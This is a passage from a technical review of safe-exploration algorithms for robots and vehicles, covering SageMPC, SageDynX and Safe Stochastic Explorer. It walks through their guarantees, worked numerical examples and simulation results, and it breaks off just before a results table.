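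If Δ is too large, ASE certifies fewer actions than it could. In the ledge example, a Δ of 0.2 would make practice useless, because a slide rate of zero on the plateau would be compatible with 10% on the ledge. If Δ is too small, ASE may certify unsafe actions. Suppose the slide rate is 12% on the gravel ledge and zero on the plateau. The rover would practice without a single slide, certify the ledge, and have a 59% chance of falling on its first trip.

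Methods that rely on distance need less information from the designer. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, estimate the safety of a state from readings within a fixed distance λ, and assume a known Lipschitz constant L. Their error bound has a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate and a fixed term L·λ. With L = 0.5 per metre and λ = 1 metre, the bound cannot fall below 0.5, however many readings the rover takes. L·λ is in effect a single Δ for all pairs of nearby states.

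That simplicity depends on Murali and colleagues' assumption that each action has one known outcome, which makes the problem easier. Their algorithm also explores the whole safe set before it pursues reward. Its main advance is that the computation per reading stays constant. With an exact Gaussian process, computation grows with the cube of the number of readings, so doubling the data requires about eight times as much computation. In tests on grid worlds and Mars terrain, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian process method, in a fraction of the time and with no violations.

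*ActSafe* (2025) also handles systems whose movements are not known in advance, but it does not use analogies between actions. It learns a probabilistic model of how the system moves, and plans optimistically about what is unknown while staying pessimistic about safety. The designer no longer has to specify which actions resemble each other, but the guarantees require the model's uncertainty estimates to be accurate, even for actions the system has never tried.

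## SageMPC: certified paths for vehicles that cannot stop or turn at will

SafeMDP, GoOSE and ASE treat movement as a series of steps between separate states. That suits a slow rover, but a car has momentum, so whether a position is safe can depend on the car's speed. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If it has certified only the next 8 metres of ground, it cannot stop in time. From 4 m/s, it would need only 1.6 metres.

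Prajapat and colleagues introduced SageMPC (Safe Guaranteed Exploration using Model Predictive Control) in 2024. It certifies whole trips instead of single steps. A model predictive controller, the kind that COAT-MPC tunes, carries out only the beginning of each plan and then plans again from the new position.

The method assumes that the designer knows exactly how the vehicle responds to its controls, as well as fixed limits such as top speed. The obstacles are unknown, and the vehicle learns about them from noisy readings of the safety function q, taken at its own position. In the simulations, q depended only on the vehicle's position on the ground, so the Gaussian process had to learn only a two-dimensional map. Speed and heading mattered only for planning.

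### Trips that end somewhere safe

Every measuring trip must start and end in a safe set, stay on certified ground, and finish within a fixed time T, called the horizon.

The safe set must lie on certified ground. The vehicle must be able to stay in the set indefinitely and to drive between any two of its points over certified ground within some fixed time. The set can be a single parking spot, or it can include every position where the vehicle could stand still on certified ground, with a small margin. This larger set grows as the vehicle certifies more ground, and returning to it may only require braking to a stop.

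An aircraft that has to keep moving could in principle use a holding circle as its safe set. But it could not use the goal-directed version of the method as published, because that version requires the goal to be a state where the vehicle can rest.

SageMPC also uses optimistic trips, which could still turn out to be safe. They obey the same rules but only need u(x) − ε ≥ 0 along the way. The basic version of SageMPC doesn't use a Lipschitz constant for either kind of trip.

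### The loop

The user supplies a loss function that is lowest at the best place to be, such as the squared distance to a destination. Unlike the objective in GoOSE, this function is known from the start. SageMPC then works as follows:

1. It finds the resting point with the lowest loss that an optimistic trip could visit. This is the goal.
2. If the vehicle's current position or a certified resting point is at least as good as the goal, the vehicle goes there and exploration ends.
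3. Otherwise, SageMPC plans a certified trip from the vehicle's current position. The trip passes through a point where the gap between u and l is at least ε, as close to the goal as possible, and ends in the safe set.
4. The vehicle drives to that point and takes a reading. SageMPC updates the bounds and returns to step 1 without completing the trip.

Sometimes step 3 finds no point with a large enough gap. Suppose the horizon is 10 seconds and the vehicle is 6 seconds from its safe set. Only 4 seconds are left for a detour, which may not be enough to reach the next useful point. When this happens, the vehicle completes its return, and SageMPC plans a new trip that can use the full horizon and may start anywhere in the safe set. This was rare in Prajapat and colleagues' simulations.

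The vehicle follows a certified plan that ends in the safe set, so it always has a certified path to that set. The bounds never loosen, so the rest of the plan stays certified after a new reading. SageMPC replaces the plan only with another certified plan that ends in the safe set.

Planning again immediately can save a lot of driving. Suppose the vehicle's base is a 10-second drive from the area it is measuring, and the measuring points are one second apart. Twenty readings take 400 seconds if the vehicle returns to base after each one, but only 39 seconds if it drives from point to point and returns once at the end.

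The loop also keeps the vehicle from getting stuck behind an obstacle. Suppose a long wall stands between a car and its destination. If the car simply drove to the certified point with the lowest loss, it would park in front of the wall. Under SageMPC, readings near the middle of the wall soon shrink the gaps there below ε. The nearest useful measuring point is then further along the wall, so the car moves outwards until it finds the end.

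The car may still zigzag between the two ends, as GoOSE's rover could, because step 3 ranks points by their distance from the goal, not by how far the car must drive to reach them. The designer can choose another distance measure, such as travel time from the measuring point to the goal.

### How many measurements it can take

SageMPC's measurement limit has the same form as COAT-MPC's, and its derivation shows where the constant C comes from.

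Suppose the model's standard deviation at a point is s just before a reading, and the sensor's noise has standard deviation σ. The reading then provides this much information about q:

information = ½·ln(1 + s²/σ²)

A vehicle learns little by measuring where it is already nearly certain. With σ = 0.1, a reading provides about 2.3 units of information where s = 1, but only 0.35 where s = 0.1 and 0.005 where s = 0.01. The total over the whole run cannot exceed γ, the most information that this number of readings can provide.

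The next step connects information to the gap. The gap between u and l is at most 2·b·s, where b is the multiplier, so its square is at most 4·b²·s². The model is scaled so that s never exceeds 1, and over that range

s² ≤ ln(1 + s²/σ²) / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

Both sides are equal at s = 0 and s = 1, and the logarithm lies above the straight line between them when plotted against s². Multiplying by 4·b² gives

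gap² ≤ C·b²·information, where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²)

Added up over n readings, this gives the cap of C·b²·γ on the squared gaps that the proofs for GoOSE and COAT-MPC also use. Since SageMPC measures only where the gap is at least ε, n·ε² ≤ C·b²·γ, or

n/(b²·γ) ≤ C/ε²

For σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, C is about 1.73 and C/ε² is about 173. With b = 4 and γ = 20, the limit is about 55,000 readings. Halving ε quadruples C/ε² to about 693.

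The number of readings can grow by more than that, because b and γ also increase with n. Suppose b²·γ grows as 10·√n. The inequality then becomes √n ≤ 1,730, which allows about 3 million readings. Halving ε changes it to √n ≤ 6,930, which allows about 48 million, or 16 times as many. If b²·γ grew as fast as n, there might be no limit. Prajapat and colleagues therefore assume that b²·γ grows more slowly than n, which holds for common kernels that describe sufficiently smooth functions.

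In the GoOSE theorem of Turchetta and colleagues, the right-hand side has an extra factor N, the number of safely reachable grid points, though as noted earlier the limit probably does not need it. If a car could safely reach every point of a 100-by-100 grid, this factor would make the right-hand side 10,000 times as large. The limit on the number of readings would grow by more than that, because b and γ increase with n. A grid that also represents motion is far bigger. With just 20 values for each of two position coordinates, a speed, a heading and a turning rate, it has 3.2 million points.

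The methods differ more in what they compute. GoOSE recomputes its whole certified set after every reading, while SageMPC only has to find one certified trip at a time, in continuous space.

The derivation works for any measuring point with a gap of at least ε, not only the one with the widest gap. SageMPC can therefore choose a useful point near its goal and keep the same limit.

The limit of n readings also limits how long exploration takes. If driving between two points of the safe set takes at most T′ seconds, each reading takes at most T + T′ seconds, so exploration ends within n·(T + T′) seconds. The vehicle then stays at a place at least as good as any that full exploration could certify at accuracy ε. From then on, its average shortfall from that standard shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the total time elapsed. If exploration takes 100 seconds with an average shortfall of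 10, the average over 1,000 seconds is at most 1.

### The pendulum that cannot turn back

The limit implies that measuring must stop, but not that the vehicle has by then answered every question it could. Prajapat and colleagues use an argument about crossing an edge to show that it has.

If no certified trip reaches a point with a gap of ε or more, then no optimistic trip visits an uncertified place. An optimistic trip that did would start in the safe set and later leave the certified region. Because l changes continuously, l would be exactly zero at the crossing, and u would be at least ε there because the trip is optimistic. The gap at the crossing would therefore be at least ε, which contradicts the assumption.

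The argument only works if the vehicle can reach the crossing and come back. The one-way pendulum mentioned earlier cannot come back. Suppose it starts at 0°, can only turn counter-clockwise, and the angles up to 40° have been certified. The lower bound reaches zero at 40°, so a reading there would help. But from there, the pendulum can return to the start only by continuing all the way round, through angles that have not been certified.

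The pendulum's certified trips therefore end well short of 40°. If they cover only the starting position, with l = 0.80 and u = 0.85, the gap of 0.05 is already below an ε of 0.1, so there is nothing left to measure. The upper bounds still allow a full turn to be safe, so a goal at 60° stays in the optimistic set. The pendulum can neither certify this goal nor rule it out, so it stays safely where it is.

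To exclude such cases, Prajapat and colleagues assume that the region of certified trips ends only where the certified ground ends or where the vehicle could not make the trip even if all the ground were safe. They prove that this holds for locally controllable systems, roughly those in which small changes to the controls can bring the vehicle to any state near its planned path. According to the paper, these include many cars, wheeled robots and drones.

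The proof assumes unlimited control inputs, which no real vehicle has. For a control such as steering, the paper suggests treating the steering angle as part of the vehicle's state and the speed of steering as the control. The angle can then have a limit, but the proof still places no limit on how fast it changes. Another assumption excludes awkward shapes, such as two safe areas that touch at a single point.

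### Tests with a simulated robot

Prajapat and colleagues compared three versions of the method on a simulated unicycle robot, which they steered by setting its linear and angular acceleration. They generated 10 random environments for each task and ran four instances in each, 40 runs in total.

| Version | After a reading | Use of a Lipschitz constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SageOC | Returns to the safe set | None |
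| SageMPC | Plans again from where it is | None |
| SageMPC-L | Plans again from where it is | Enlarges the certified set |

SageMPC-L measures only where l(x) ≤ 0. The Gaussian process alone would not certify these points, but the Lipschitz step from a nearby point does. For example, if l = 0.9 at one point and L = 0.5 per metre, the step certifies the ground 1.5 metres away, even if the lower bound there is −0.2. The edge-crossing argument still holds because the enlarged set can end only at points where l(x) ≤ 0. SageMPC-L can therefore skip measurements in the interior and stop earlier.

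In the full-exploration task, the robot headed for the most uncertain place it could safely visit. All three versions explored the whole region they could certify, without a violation. SageMPC-L finished first, followed by SageMPC and then SageOC. The safe set was just the starting position and the horizon was one second, so full exploration covered only the ground within a one-second round trip.

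In the goal-directed task, the robot had to get as close as possible to a random destination, which was sometimes unsafe. All versions reached the best position they could certify, and they ranked in the same order as before. SageMPC-L had a smaller advantage here because a robot heading for an uncertified goal already takes most of its readings near the edge.

These results show the benefit of immediate replanning and of knowing a Lipschitz constant. They do not show what goal direction saves, because the tests did not compare a full explorer with a goal-directed one on the same task. The tests also included no competing algorithm.

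The conditions were favourable too. The environments came from Gaussian processes, SageMPC-L was given the true Lipschitz constant, and in the full-exploration test the sensor noise had a standard deviation of only 0.0001. All the simulations used a fixed multiplier of about 1.7 instead of the theorem's value.

### Demonstrations with a simulated car

The next simulations used a car, which cannot turn on the spot, so it has to plan curved paths. Its safe set contained every place on certified ground where it could stand still. A plan could therefore end with the car braking to a stop, and 25 planning steps were enough, compared with 80 for the robot.

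| Environment | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Many scattered obstacles | Reached the destination |
| One large obstacle in the way | Reached the destination after exploring almost the whole area |
| Destination on unsafe ground | Stopped at the best reachable point without exploring the whole area |

The car never hit an obstacle. In the second environment, where the straight route was closed, it needed 146 readings and explored nearly everything, which shows how little goal direction may save in such cases. The third environment shows that ruling out a destination does not always require a full search.

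One iteration of the planning program took 9.82 milliseconds on average on a 2.3 GHz Intel i7 processor. Prajapat and colleagues allowed at most 20 iterations per plan. The slowest plan took 258.7 milliseconds, in the environment with the large obstacle, where the accumulated readings slowed the calculations. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers about 2.6 metres in that time, so on a real car the program would have to plan from a predicted position or let the car follow its old plan in the meantime.

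The theorem requires certified ground at every instant, but the planning program checks only the end of each planning step. The program also sets the duration of each step, and the published formulation limits only the total time, so a long step could cross a narrow strip of uncertified ground between two checks. The simulations had no violations, but a real vehicle would need a limit on step duration or additional checks along the path.

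The simulated car also moved exactly as its model predicted. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) points out that an accurate model is rarely available in practice. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, drop the requirement for an accurate model and let the vehicle learn how it moves.

### An earlier controller that plans two routes

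Soloperto, Mesbah and Allgöwer (2022), in *Safe Exploration and Escape Local Minima with Model Predictive Control*, had already designed a predictive controller for vehicles among unknown obstacles. It also needs an exact model of the vehicle's motion, but it replaces the Gaussian process with a sensor, such as a lidar, that detects every obstacle within a certain distance without error.

At each moment the controller plans two routes that begin with the same control input. The learning route may cross unknown ground if that looks faster. The backup route stays on ground that the sensor has already shown to be safe. The vehicle carries out only the shared input before the controller plans again, so it can always continue along a safe backup. The controller optimises almost entirely for the learning route, so the vehicle heads towards unexplored ground only when a better route might lie there.

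With only two routes, the vehicle can end up waiting forever. Soloperto and colleagues illustrate this with a system at position 2 whose goal is position 0. Moving there directly is safe but has a cost of 10. Waiting for one step has a cost of 2. A route through position 1 would also have a cost of only 2, but position 1 is not known to be safe, so the system may not move there now. The learning route with the lowest cost is to wait once and then go through position 1, for a total of 4. At the next step the situation is the same, so the system waits again.

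SageMPC prevents this with a constraint that the backup route's cost must fall over time, apart from an allowance that shrinks with each wait. When the allowance runs out, the system can no longer wait and makes the direct move. The constraint gives little weight to the cost of driving, so a long detour counts as progress if it ends closer to the destination.

They tested this on a simulated car with a sensor range of 2.5 metres and two overlapping obstacles directly ahead. Without the constraint, the car stopped in front of them. With the constraint, it reversed, drove around them, and after 60 seconds settled at the reachable point closest to its destination.

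The theorem guarantees only that the car stays safe and comes to rest. A big enough obstacle can still stop it for good if the way around is longer than the controller can plan ahead, or leads beyond its sensor's range from there. In their 2024 paper, Prajapat and colleagues object that optimistic planning with a backup ensures safety without guaranteeing sufficient exploration. SageMPC keeps measuring until no better goal remains possible, and the number of measurements this can take is bounded.

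The two methods also suit different hazards. For a car that can detect walls with lidar, the 2022 controller avoids having to choose a kernel, a multiplier or a limit B on q. But lidar may not reveal whether the ground ahead is too soft to drive on. The vehicle then needs to use readings from the ground it has already covered to infer whether the next stretch is safe, as SageMPC does with its Gaussian process.

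## Learning unknown dynamics only as far as the task needs

SageMPC can steer a vehicle to an exact measurement point because the vehicle's response to its controls is known in advance. In their 2025 paper, Prajapat and colleagues consider the opposite case, where the obstacles and other limits are known but how the system moves is not. Their algorithm, SageDynX, learns how the system moves in one continuous run, without resetting the machine between trials.

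Safe exploration is harder when the dynamics are unknown, because errors in the predicted movement add up. If a drone drifts sideways 0.1 m/s faster than expected, it is half a metre off course after five seconds, possibly in a place where its drift is even less certain. It cannot follow a planned path exactly and may never reach the state it was meant to measure. ASE also learns how a system moves, but only for systems with a finite number of states.

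### Safe under every plausible model

SageDynX predicts the next state from the current state and the control input, using a separate Gaussian process for each state variable, such as height or speed. It considers a model of the movement plausible if the model stays within the confidence bounds everywhere. More data can only remove models from this set.

A policy here covers a fixed number of steps. The algorithm distinguishes two kinds:

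- A **certified policy** keeps the system within its limits under every plausible model, whatever the noise, and ends in a known safe set.
- An **optimistic policy** does the same under at least one plausible model, while staying at least ε inside every limit.

Suppose a drone has to fly through a 1-metre-wide gate 4 seconds away and can hover safely on the far side. Wind pushes it to the right at an unknown steady speed between −0.1 and 0.3 m/s, and ε is 0.1 metres.

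| Aim | Position at the gate, right of centre | Certified? | Optimistic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | −0.4 to 1.2 m | No | Yes |
| 0.6 m to the left | −1.0 to 0.6 m | No | Yes |
| 2 m to the left | −2.4 to −0.8 m | No | No |

No aim is certified yet, because the possible positions span 1.6 metres and the gate is 1 metre wide. If practice in open air narrows the drift to between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, the possible positions span 0.4 metres. Aiming 0.6 metres to the left then takes the drone through the gate within 0.2 metres of the centre under every plausible model, so this policy becomes certified.

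### Learning from a missed target

To explore, the algorithm looks for a certified policy that would pass through an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. The real system may miss that state. If it stays close to the predicted path, it still collects data near the uncertain state. If it ends up far from the path, the prediction was wrong somewhere along the way, and the data collected there help to correct it.

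The proof uses two thresholds for the gap between the upper and lower bounds. The target must have a gap of at least ε_d, and a reading counts as informative if the gap there is at least ε_c, which is smaller. Suppose the real path contained no informative reading. Each step would then add at most ε_c plus the noise to the distance between the real and predicted paths. It would also multiply the existing distance by at most L + L_w, where L limits how far one step can spread neighbouring states apart, and L_w limits how fast the gap changes with distance. Over a trip of H steps, the distance would stay below S·(ε_c + noise), where

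S = 1 + (L + L_w) + (L + L_w)² + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)

The gap at the target could then exceed ε_c by at most L_w times that distance. Prajapat and colleagues therefore set

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·S·(ε_c + noise)

A target with a gap this large contradicts the assumption, so every trip gives at least one informative reading.

With L = 1, L_w = 0.1, ε_c = 0.1 and noise of at most 0.01, ε_d is 0.17 for a 5-step trip and 2.1 for a 31-step trip. So on a long trip, the system has to aim at a much more uncertain state to guarantee that it learns anything.

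### When further learning is no longer worthwhile

Repeating such trips until no uncertain target remains would explore everything the system can safely reach. SageDynX usually stops earlier, by comparing what the system could still hope to earn with what it can already guarantee:

1. It finds the optimistic policy with the highest reward under any plausible model.
2. It finds the certified policy with the highest guaranteed reward. This is the reward predicted by the mean model, minus a deduction for uncertainty along the path.
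3. If the two rewards are close enough, the system returns to the safe set and uses the certified policy from then on.
4. Otherwise, the algorithm plans a certified trip towards an uncertain state. The designer can make it favour states near the optimistic policy's path.
5. The system follows the trip until it has an informative reading. The algorithm updates the model and goes back to step 1, without first returning the system to the safe set.

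If step 4 finds no suitable target, the system goes back to the safe set and plans from there, as with SageMPC.

Suppose the tolerance is 5 points. If the optimistic policy could earn 100 and the best certified policy guarantees 80, exploration continues. If later readings change these figures to 92 and 89, exploration stops, even if the optimistic policy is still uncertified. Unlike GoOSE, SageDynX can leave that policy's safety undecided, because certifying it could add at most 3 points.

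### The guarantee and its conditions

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a limit, and exploration ends after at most n trips, where

n/(b²·γ) ≤ C′/ε_c² and C′ = 8H/ln(1 + H/σ²)

Over a fixed number of steps, the final policy's reward is within a fixed multiple of ε of the best reward that any safe policy connected to the known ones could achieve. This comparison does not extend to the machine's whole working life.

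C′ is larger than the constant C in SageMPC's limit because the model may receive all of a trip's readings at once, and some of them are redundant. With σ = 0.1 and H = 31, C′ is about 31 and C is 1.73. Each trip takes up to H steps, so the total time is at most n·H steps.

The same limit applies to full exploration, so, as with GoOSE, the theorem does not prove that following the task saves time. Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower limit that no algorithm can beat in the worst case. For the squared exponential kernel and d state variables, the lower limit grows as (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(d/2), and SageDynX's upper limit grows as (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(2d). They describe this as close to optimal, but with four state variables and ε = 0.01, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 9,500, ignoring constants.

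The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- **Noise.** No disturbance ever exceeds a known size. The authors acknowledge that planning for the worst disturbance at every step may be too cautious.
- **Smoothness.** The designer knows a limit B for each state variable's dynamics. The dynamics, rewards and policies must also have Lipschitz constants.
- **A safe set.** A known controller can keep the system in this set under every plausible model, and the system can travel between any two of its states within a fixed time. For the reward guarantee, the model must already be accurate to within ε_c inside the set.

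Designers can build a safe set by sampling plausible models near a resting state and finding a region where one controller stabilises them all. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) instead start from a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or old data, and fall back on it when exploration becomes too risky. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts from a linear approximation of the dynamics and learns the rest during operation.

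The noise also limits how small ε can be. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and noise of at most 0.01 metres, the proof requires an ε of at least 0.19 metres for trips of 5 steps and about 138 metres for trips of 31 steps, because small errors can grow at every step. A margin of 138 metres would be useless in the car test below, where the track is 80 metres long. If feedback control pulls neighbouring paths together by 20% per step, so that L = 0.8, the minimum for 31 steps falls to about 0.55 metres. The theorem is therefore much more useful for systems that a controller can stabilise strongly.

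### Safe policies beyond an unsafe gap

The guarantee compares the final policy only with safe policies that are connected to the known ones. A policy is connected if the designer could gradually turn it into a certified policy while keeping every policy in between safe.

Suppose a small car faces a ditch with a ramp in front of it. At up to 3 m/s it can brake before the ditch, at 8 m/s or more it would clear the ditch and land safely, and at any speed in between it falls in. If the car raises its speed gradually from 3 m/s, it reaches the unsafe speeds before it reaches 8 m/s. The jump is safe but disconnected from the safe low speeds, so the theorem does not guarantee that SageDynX will find it. The algorithm might still certify the jump if it learned enough from driving elsewhere about how the car moves at high speed. Without such data, the car would need a method like GoSafeOpt, which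 looks for ways across uncertified gaps.

Two policies can be connected even if the most direct change from one to the other is unsafe. A car can pass a pillar on the left or on the right, and a policy halfway between the two hits the pillar. But the left-hand policy can change gradually into one that stops before the pillar, then into one that stops further to the right, and finally into the right-hand policy.

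### Tests on a pendulum, a drone and a car

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on three simulated machines, with 10 random runs for each and plans of 31 steps.

| Machine | State variables | Starting data | Sampled models per plan | Length of a step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 27 points | 50 | 0.015 s |
| Drone | 6 | 256 points | 15 | 0.1 s |
| Car | 4 | 64 points | 15 | 0.06 s |

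The pendulum had to swing close to a target without hitting a wall or turning too fast. The drone traced a heart shape in a steady wind while staying within limits on its position and speed. The car followed a line around an oval track. The score was cumulative regret, measured here as the summed distance at each step between the machine and one whose controller knew the dynamics exactly.

In the drone and car tests, SageDynX broke no limits and had about a tenth of the regret of either competing method. The first competitor used only the starting data, and the second explored before pursuing the task. The pendulum test included only the first competitor. It avoided high speeds because its model was too uncertain, and it strayed far from the best path, while SageDynX came closer to that path as it learned.

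Unlike the SageMPC tests, these tests compare exploring for the task with exploring first. But the size of the advantage from exploring for the task depends on how long the two-stage method explored first. The tests used 500 steps for the drone, enough to trace the whole heart once, and 1,000 steps for the car, or two laps. The two-stage method ignored the task during that time, so much of its regret was inevitable. A shorter first stage might have narrowed the difference. The regret figures also do not show how much data either method needed.

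The absence of violations is encouraging, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover these tests. A computer cannot check every plausible model, so the program checked each plan against a few sampled ones. In theory, it should then keep an extra margin from every limit to allow for the models it missed. The authors left out this margin and instead chose a number of samples that seemed to give good coverage. If a fixed plan would fail for 5% of the models, the chance that random sampling misses all of them is 46% with 15 samples and 8% with 50. The program also planned fixed sequences of inputs, so its predictions did not include the feedback corrections that keep errors from growing.

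### Whether planning is fast enough

Computing one sequence of inputs for the car took 32 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor with a graphics card, which fits within the car's 60-millisecond step. However, the car's model combined only nine chosen functions with unknown weights, and the drone's had 21. Such a model is fast, but it can only learn movements that its functions can describe.

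A standard Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel is more flexible, but its computation grows steeply with the number of readings. Faster approximations have existed for years, but Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, point out that these lacked the error bounds a safety certificate needs, which must hold at all points simultaneously.

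Their own approximation has such bounds. It represents the unknown part of the dynamics as a sum of sine and cosine waves with frequencies from a fixed grid, and leaves out waves with little influence. The confidence bounds include an allowance for the missing waves. The amount of computation then depends on the number of waves instead of the number of readings.

Jagdt and colleagues tested their approximation on a simulated pendulum, using an older safe predictive controller instead of SageDynX. The controller explored about as well with it as with an exact Gaussian process. The time per planning round hardly changed as the starting data grew, so the approximation was faster than the exact process on larger datasets. Its run times varied more because the number of waves depended on the settings fitted in each run.

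The timing test was much easier than flying a drone because it planned only two steps ahead and restarted the pendulum after each exploration step. The number of waves can also grow quickly with the number of dimensions. If the selected frequencies cover a region 11 grid points wide along each axis, the pendulum needs about 700 waves for its three dimensions (two state variables and one input), while the drone would need about 3.4 million for its eight. The method makes safe planning with large datasets more practical for small systems, but probably not for a machine as complex as the drone, unless its dynamics are smooth enough to need far fewer frequencies.

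## When movements have random outcomes: Safe Stochastic Explorer

In June 2023, NASA's Curiosity rover slipped in sand while climbing a 23° slope on Mars. It veered off its route and drove a wheel up onto a rock, according to *Curiosity's Navcams View Its Wheels* (2023), a photo note from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission. The slope was within the 25° limit that Turchetta and colleagues set for their simulated rovers, but a certificate for the intended route would not have covered the rock beside it.

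In a February 2026 preprint, Shinde, Hirsch, Yip and Herbert extended GoOSE to robots that can slip like this. Their algorithm, Safe Stochastic Explorer, still learns an unknown safety function q from noisy readings, but a move can now have several outcomes. The designer must describe these outcomes in advance, whereas ASE learns their probabilities from experience.

### Why a path certified cell by cell can fail

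GoOSE certifies a route by certifying the cells along it, because Turchetta and colleagues assume that moves go as intended. In Shinde and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot that tries to drive east always moves one column east but may drift one row north or south. It has a 35% chance of reaching the intended cell and a 32.5% chance of reaching each of the two diagonal neighbours.

Suppose a passage one cell wide runs east between two unsafe rows, and GoOSE has correctly certified every cell in it. Each move along the passage has a 35% chance of avoiding an accident, so the robot has only a 4.3% chance (0.35³) of driving three cells safely.

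Even if the robot checks that the next cell is safe before every move, it can slip and land in an unsafe one. A slip can also leave it in a safe cell from which every further move might end on unsafe ground.

### Three tests for a new state

Safe Stochastic Explorer adds a state to the certified set only if it passes three tests:

1. The state is safe in itself, judged as in GoOSE.
2. The robot can return from it to the previously certified set, whatever slips occur, without ever leaving the states that pass the first test.
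3. Some move from a certified state could land there, and every other possible landing point of that move also passes the first two tests.

For the return test, the algorithm works outwards from the previously certified set. It adds a state if some move from that state might land in the set built so far and cannot land outside the states that pass the first test. When it can add nothing more, it discards the states it did not reach, because the robot could slip into one of them and have no way back. It then repeats this with the remaining states until a round discards nothing.

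The test requires only some chance of getting back. This is enough because a failed attempt always leaves the robot in another state that has passed the test, so it can keep trying. If the robot has at least a 20% chance of getting back within ten moves from every such state, the chance that it hasn't returned after 500 moves is below 0.002%. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same computation to find all the states from which a system can reach a target with probability 1.

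The tests depend on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so a slip with a 1% chance restricts the robot as much as one with a 32.5% chance.

Dead-end passages show how the return test works. Suppose each passage is ten cells long and opens off a wide certified field, with unsafe ground on both sides and at the far end. Every cell in each passage is safe in itself.

| Width of passage | Cells in passage | Cells GoOSE would certify | Cells that pass all three tests |
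| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cell | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 cells | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 cells | 30 | 30 | 28 |

In the widest passage, the robot can drive along the middle row, where a slip only puts it in an outer row. From there it can drive back towards the middle, and a slip only shifts it one cell along the passage. The two excluded cells are the far corners, where that shift could push it onto the unsafe ground at the end.

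In the passage two cells wide, driving lengthwise is never safe, but the robot can drive across from one row to the other. Each crossing may shift it one column in either direction. In the tenth and last column, that shift could end on unsafe ground, so the algorithm discards the column. A robot in the ninth column could slip into the tenth, so the algorithm discards the ninth too. It continues this way back to the first column, from which the robot can drive straight out into the field.

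If the same passage led to another wide certified area, all its cells would pass because there would be no dead end. But the robot could only get through by crossing back and forth until its slips carried it to the far end. Shinde and colleagues' planner would not find this route, because it assumes that each move has its most likely outcome, and a crossing most likely makes no progress along the passage. They note that a more sophisticated planner could replace it, as long as every planned move stays within the states that pass the return test.

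The algorithm chooses its measurements the same way GoOSE does. If the robot slips off its planned path on the way to a measuring point, it plans a new path from where it lands.

### Landing anywhere in a continuous space

In a continuous space, Shinde and colleagues model the landing point as a Gaussian around the intended one. Their method calculates a single lower bound for the whole landing distribution and allows the move if that bound is at least zero. A rule that allowed no chance of an unsafe landing would forbid every move on any map with a hazard, because a Gaussian gives every region of the map a nonzero probability.

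The bound has to account for uncertainty about where the robot will land as well as about q itself. The variance of q at the random landing point is

average model variance + variance of the model's mean across the landing points

Suppose the robot aims for a point near a crater, and the model's prediction at that point has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean falls by 2 per metre towards the crater, and slipping gives the landing point a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in that direction. Without slipping, the lower bound, set two standard deviations below the mean, would be 0.8. With slipping, the standard deviation rises to √(0.1² + (2 × 0.3)²) ≈ 0.61, which lowers the bound to −0.22, so the robot isn't allowed to make the move.

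The method treats q at the landing point as Gaussian. This is accurate in the crater example, where the mean changes at a steady rate, but only approximate on more varied ground. If the landing area contains a small, deep pit, the real risk may be higher than the bound implies.

The algorithm also guards against unsafe ground between two safe points. If the points are a distance d apart, q can be at most L·d/2 lower between them, so the algorithm requires q to be at least L·d/2 at both points. With L = 0.5 per metre and steps of 0.5 metres, the minimum is 0.125 instead of zero.

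Each of these checks covers a single move, but risk accumulates over many moves. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) points out that a plan can meet a risk limit at every step and still have a poor chance of completing its mission safely. Adding up the risks of all the moves gives a valid upper bound on the total risk, but *CC-VPSTO* (2024), which presents a planning method for robot arms, notes that this sum ignores how uncertainty at one moment is related to uncertainty at the next.

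*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) uses a barrier function, which can limit the risk over a whole run. The function is low where the system starts, high in unsafe states, and decreases on average with every move. For example, if it is never negative, starts at 0.02 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%.

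The continuous version of Safe Stochastic Explorer also drops the return test. The robot checks that its next landing is likely to be safe, but not that it will have a safe move afterwards, so it can get stuck. That may be acceptable for a ground robot that can stand still until someone helps it, but a machine that has to keep moving would have no safe option left.

### Lowering the multiplier when exploration stalls

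A robot that slips a lot may have no useful move that passes the landing check. Shinde and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version, which multiplies b by 0.99 each time the algorithm finds no new state to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45.

In the crater example, a multiplier of 1.45 raises the lower bound from −0.22 to 0.12, so the robot may now make the move it previously had to avoid. The chance of an unsafe landing is still about 5%. The robot is accepting weaker evidence and has learned nothing new about the crater.

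A Gaussian variable has a 7.4% chance of falling more than 1.45 standard deviations below its mean, compared with 0.13% for 3 standard deviations. The algorithm can lower the multiplier automatically or show the reduced value to a person before the robot moves. Asking a person makes more sense when an accident would be irreversible, because they can decide whether the goal is worth the extra risk.

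### Results on simulated ground

Shinde and colleagues tested both versions in eight simulated environments, each a square 20 units wide, with hazards such as craters, quicksand and landmines. The robot had to reach a goal region, and a run counted as a violation if the hazard level exceeded 4. In this report's notation, q is 4 minus the hazard level.

They compared their method with GoOSE, which they had modified to check the intended next state before every move and plan again if it looked unsafe. In 80 trials on a grid, with only 35% of moves going as intended, the results were:

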